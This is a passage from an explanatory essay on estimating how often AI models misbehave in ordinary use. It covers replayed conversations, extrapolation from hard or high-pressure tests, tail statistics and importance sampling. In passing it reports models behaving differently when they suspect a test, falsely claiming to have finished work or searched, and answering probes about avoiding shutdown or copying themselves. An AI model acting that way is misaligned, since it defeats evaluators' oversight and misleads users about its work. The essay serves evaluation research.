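Test awareness can also differ between versions of the same model. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compared two open models that were the same except that one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful answers. The version with more training mentioned tests about twice as often, so a correction for awareness based on one version could be wrong for the next. In one case described in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

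Evaluators could reduce the distortion by making the test equally suspicious at each level of pressure. If the high-pressure version includes a dramatic email about replacing the assistant, the mild version could include an equally dramatic email about replacing the office printers. After each run, they could ask the model whether it thought it was being tested. Similar answers at both levels would make it less likely that suspicion had changed the curve's shape, although the overall rate could still be too high or too low.

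## Can the mild end be measured directly and used to check an extrapolation?

Evaluators can avoid many of these distortions by measuring behavior in real conversations instead of invented scenarios. An unreleased model has no real conversations, so Williams and colleagues used conversations with the model it was about to replace.

### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, researchers pick a random user message from the old model's ChatGPT traffic and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The share of replies it flags for each kind is the forecast rate. After the release, the researchers run the same grader on the new model's real traffic to see how close the forecasts were.

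Replayed conversations include each kind of pressure about as often as real traffic does. If one real conversation in 500 includes an angry user with a deadline, so does about one replayed conversation in 500, and nobody has to estimate that share. The method therefore forecasts an overall rate without extrapolating across levels of pressure. It does extrapolate from the old model's conversations to the new model's, which works only if people use both models in much the same way.

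Replayed conversations also look less like tests. When GPT-5.2 sorted transcripts, it classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The share for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share for real ones.

Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with real rates for 20 categories in each of three releases. The correlation on a log scale was 0.91, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

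That correlation mostly reflects which kinds of misbehavior are common, so it is less impressive than it sounds. In GPT-5.4's traffic, rates for different kinds ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 replies. The published figures for that model give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that just repeats the previous model's rates.

In the comparison the researchers had planned, the simulation did not outperform that simple forecast overall. It was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the better forecast in 8. A developer would therefore learn most from a simulation when the new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a warning is most useful.

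The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers then had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removes any difference in users. Most of the error remained, so it came from differences between the replay software and the real product. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

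Agents are harder to replay because their work depends on files and services that have since changed, and an untested model can't safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses, in a test on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. Another model, asked which of two continuations was real, picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time once the simulator had access to the original session, the matching code, past tool responses and read-only services. Access to the original session also lets the simulator reproduce tool failures, which matters because unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior.

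The method still can't reliably detect new behaviors below the 0.003% threshold. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. For outside evaluators, the larger obstacle is access to the conversations. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

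### Converting hard-prompt results into ordinary rates

The same study included a direct attempt to turn rates from difficult tests into rates in ordinary use. It used OpenAI's prompts that had caused trouble before, called "Challenging Prompts". For each kind of disallowed content, the researchers fitted this equation to three earlier GPT-5 models:

ln(rate in real use) = α × ln(failure rate on hard prompts) + β

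They then inserted GPT-5.4's results on the hard prompts. The table compares both kinds of forecast with the real rates, per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate | Replay forecast | Hard-prompt forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 92.1 | 53.9 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 |
| Violence | 13.7 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
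| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 5.5 | 4.5 |

Seven of the nine hard-prompt forecasts are within a factor of about two, even though conversion factors vary widely between categories. This accuracy is possible because the equation has a separate α and β for each category and draws on closely related models. The other two forecasts are too low by factors of 16 and more than 30. In both categories, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the hard prompts, which gives little information about how far the ordinary rate is below the detectable level.

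Hard prompts also predicted poorly whether misbehavior would rise or fall. Among 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the hard prompts in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where they produced no failures in any model and so indicated no change.

The comparison in the table is not a clean test, because the researchers found an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the real rates. Fixing it improved those forecasts, but the simulation still did better. The researchers don't count the result as confirmation of their original hypothesis.

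### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues forecast behavior too rare to appear in a small test by using each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces the bad behavior. This probability can be measurable even if the query never produces a bad answer in testing. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of queries rises.

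They convert each probability p into a score:

s = −ln(−ln p)

For the highest scores, they assume a straight line:

ln(share of queries scoring above s) = a × s + b

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The riskiest query among n is roughly the one that only a share of 1/n exceeds, so its score and probability are

sₙ = −(ln n + b)/a and pₙ = exp(−exp(−sₙ))

The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. They call this the Gumbel-tail method, after a distribution that statisticians use to model extreme values.

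Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has an elicitation probability p of 1% and the tenth riskiest has 0.1%. Their values of −ln p are 4.6 and 6.9, so a query that is ten times rarer has a value two thirds as large. If the line continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries has a value of 3.07, or a probability of 4.6%. For 100,000 queries, the value is 2.05 and the probability is 13%.

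The accuracy figures date from early 2025 and concern Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The main experiments forecast the highest probability of a model giving out dangerous chemical or biological information. When the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings they tried. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

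Another experiment is closer to misbehavior under ordinary conditions. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. They used a small test to forecast the highest probability of a misaligned answer, and the forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the small test had produced a misaligned answer with a probability above 50%. Those are the cases where an evaluator would need a forecast, because the behavior hasn't yet appeared. A model may also act differently at work than its answers on a questionnaire suggest.

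The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so it extrapolates only to a larger number of similar queries. An evaluator could extrapolate from a thousand calm travel bookings to a million, but not from bookings made under threat to calm ones.

Even when the extrapolation is only over volume, a small test may miss a whole kind of query. If one booking in 5,000 involves a failed payment, a test of 1,000 bookings has an 82% chance of including none, in which case its ten highest scores can't show how the model handles one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* that the method normally tends to overestimate risk, which is the safer error. A rare kind of query with a high failure rate counteracts that tendency if it occurs in use but not in the test.

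### Drawing from a model that misbehaves more often

Importance sampling estimates a rare behavior's rate with the help of a second model, the sampler, that shows the behavior often. Evaluators draw outputs from the sampler and weight each one by how much less likely it is under the model they care about, the target:

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over the bad outputs of (probability under the target)/(probability under the sampler)

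Here k is the number of outputs drawn, good and bad. Suppose a bad output has a probability of 0.1 under the sampler and 0.00001 under the target, so its weight is 0.0001. In 1,000 draws it appears about 100 times, and the weights sum to about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00001, the correct rate. If evaluators sampled directly from the target, they would need an average of 100,000 runs to see it once.

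The weight serves the same purpose as an acceleration factor. Engineers have to assume that their factor still holds in normal use, but evaluators use the two models' probabilities to compute the weight of every output.

Exact weights make the estimate right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the target has a second bad output with a probability of 0.00002, and the sampler produces it once in 100,000 draws. In 99 out of 100 batches of 1,000 draws, it never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00001, a third of the true total of 0.00003. In the remaining one, it appears once with a weight of 2, and the estimate jumps to about 0.002, nearly 70 times too high.

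Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that long outputs make this worse because the weight of an output is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If each token were 1% more likely under one model than under the other, the ratio for 1,000 tokens would be about 21,000.

Several groups built estimators of this kind in 2026. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples and could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Most of their queries were harmful requests, but they also measured flattery and made-up facts in answers to harmless, leading questions. Those questions still made the behavior more likely than usual, and the rate for a typical safe prompt would have been too low to check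 by direct sampling.

Yang and colleagues tested their estimator on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. In one family of tests, for events rarer than one in 10 million, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, including the computation needed to build the sampler. On the smaller of their two models, 95% of repeated estimates for these events were within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. The models had about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events were much simpler than an agent deceiving its user.

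These methods extrapolate from one model to another on the same prompt, whereas changing the pressure changes the prompt. In principle, evaluators could use the same arithmetic to extrapolate between prompts. Angell and colleagues list prompting as one possible way to make a sampler, so the model under a high-pressure prompt could be the sampler and the same model under the mild prompt could be the target. Evaluators would weight each output by its probability after the mild prompt divided by its probability after the high-pressure one. If the tools respond identically in both cases, their part of the ratio cancels out. This would give the mild rate without a response curve or a pressure scale. But a model under threat tends to write about the threat, and such text is very unlikely after a calm prompt. The high-pressure runs might therefore contain few of the outputs in which the model would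 misbehave under calm conditions.

Conversations can also be weighted. Williams and colleagues suggest that future simulations could replay more of the conversations likely to go wrong and then correct for the imbalance. If tools fail in 1% of real conversations and evaluators raise that share to 50%, each conversation with a tool failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the others gets 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Evaluators would have many more tool failures to study, and the weighted results would still reflect how often tools fail in real conversations.

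Evaluators need a model's token probabilities to weight its outputs, and companies often don't share them. The method used by Eshra and colleagues needs only the model's answers. They raise the severity threshold in stages and multiply the shares of answers that pass each stage, so three stages of 10% each give a probability of 0.1%. With as few as 200 answers, they estimated how often models including GPT-5.4 write excessively long responses. But they drew their prompts from an artificial distribution and say their figures don't estimate how common the behavior is in real use. The method also requires a behavior that can be measured by degree, such as writing long responses.

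### Two estimates from the same runs

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) includes the kind of check that pressure extrapolation needs. The study looked at coding mistakes that extra training had made rare in Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model should compare two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and it fails if it writes a plain equality test. The researchers measured how often each mistake occurred in a version of the model where it was common, extrapolated to versions where it was rare, and compared the forecasts with independent direct counts. Of 41 forecasts, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rate.

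Their versions lie along a numerical scale, α, on which the mistake becomes steadily more common. From one batch of 1,024 runs at a point α*, they extend a straight line:

ln(rate at α) = ln(rate at α*) + (α − α*) × slope

The researchers obtain the slope of ln(rate) from measurements at one point, although a slope normally requires two or more. They calculate how quickly each failed output they sampled would become more likely as α rises, and the average over the failures is the slope at that point. They follow an earlier method, from Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, that fits a line to several points.

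They also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same runs. The line is accurate only if the log of the rate really is straight, while the weights are reliable only if the sampler makes the same mistakes as the target. Four of their harder coding tasks show what can happen:

| Directly measured rate | Line estimate ÷ measured rate | Weighted estimate ÷ measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72% | 1.2 | 0.94 |
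| 0.39% | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| 0.012% | 1.3 | 0.013 |
| 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

In the third row, the sampler's failures included none of the failing programs from the direct counts, so the weighted estimate was nearly 80 times too low. The line's estimate was close there but five times too high in the second row. A large gap between the two estimates means at least one is wrong, but a small gap doesn't show that either is right. In the last row, they differ only threefold and both are far too low.

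Reichherzer and colleagues also had advantages that evaluators testing the effects of pressure lack. Distances on the scale α are exact, and they could use it to avoid versions where the mistake was so common that the line began to bend. They also worked with one small model and short pieces of code, so their success rate may not carry over to long office tasks.

### A study that could test pressure extrapolation

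To check an extrapolation from high-pressure tests, researchers need a misbehavior common enough to count directly at the mild end. False claims of having finished work are a good candidate. GPT-5.4 made them in 259 of every 100,000 replies in real ChatGPT traffic, so 40,000 ordinary runs at that rate would contain about 100.

The researchers would define several levels of pressure, most of them mild, and start every run afresh. The levels should differ in only one respect, such as how soon the work is due, and the tools should work equally well at every level. The researchers would put most of the runs at the low end, as engineers do, and leave the mildest level out of the fit so they could check the extrapolation against it.

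Suppose they use the levels from the earlier example and hold out level 0. The table lists the cases they observe at the other levels and the numbers that three curves predict.

| Level | Runs | Cases observed | Straight line | Bending line | Line with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 3 | 500 | 25 | 25 | 28 | 25 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 1 | 6,000 | 14 | 14 | 11 | 18 |
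| 0 | 40,000 | held out | 20 | 9 | 57 |

All three curves use log odds. The first falls by the same amount at each step, and the second falls faster at lower levels. The third is a straight line plus a background rate of 0.1% that doesn't depend on pressure. Chance could easily explain the small differences at levels 1 to 4, so the data give no reason to reject any of the curves. But at level 0, the highest forecast is about six times the lowest.

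A researcher who fitted only the straight line would get a 95% interval of about 11 to 35 cases, and both of the other forecasts fall outside it. That interval accounts only for chance variation. To account for the choice of curve as well, it should run from the lowest limit among all the curves that fit to the highest. Here that would be at least 9 to 57 cases, or a rate of 0.02% to 0.14%. Uncertainty about the spacing between levels would widen it further.

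Researchers would publish the curves and the interval before running level 0. If the 40,000 held-out runs produced 20 cases, the true average for that many runs could plausibly be about 12 to 31, which favors the straight line over the other two forecasts. With only 4,000 runs, they would expect about two cases under the straight line and one under the bending line, a difference too small to distinguish the two forecasts.

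Forecasts fixed in advance can still contain errors. Williams and colleagues had registered theirs, but after seeing the results they found a copying error in the previous model's rate for fabricated facts. With the correct figure, their simulation no longer looked better on average than the forecast that repeats old rates. A second team could check the inputs before anyone sees the held-out results.

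Adding scenarios matters as much as adding runs. In Angell and colleagues' tests, rewording a request without changing its meaning could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. If one scenario in 100 caused all the misbehavior, a set of 40 scenarios would have a 67% chance of including none of them, and a set of 400 would have a 2% chance. Researchers should therefore use many scenarios with relatively few runs each.

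The researchers could divide the held-out runs between the scenarios used in the fit and new ones that nobody had tuned. If the forecast holds for the old scenarios but fails for the new ones, the problem may be the choice of scenarios rather than the curve. If it fails for both, the curve or the pressure scale is probably wrong. Some of the new scenarios could start from real conversations, which would bring level 0 closer to ordinary use. The researchers could then add pressure to copies of those conversations for the higher levels.

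One successful forecast could be luck, so the researchers would repeat the exercise with different models and kinds of misbehavior. Across 20 forecasts, about 19 of the 95% intervals should contain the measured rate. If only 12 do, the intervals are too narrow, even if the forecasts correlate well with the results. The forecasts should also beat simple alternatives, such as repeating the previous model's mild rate or dividing the high-pressure odds by a common factor. Otherwise, the evaluators have learned nothing new about the mild end from the high-pressure runs.
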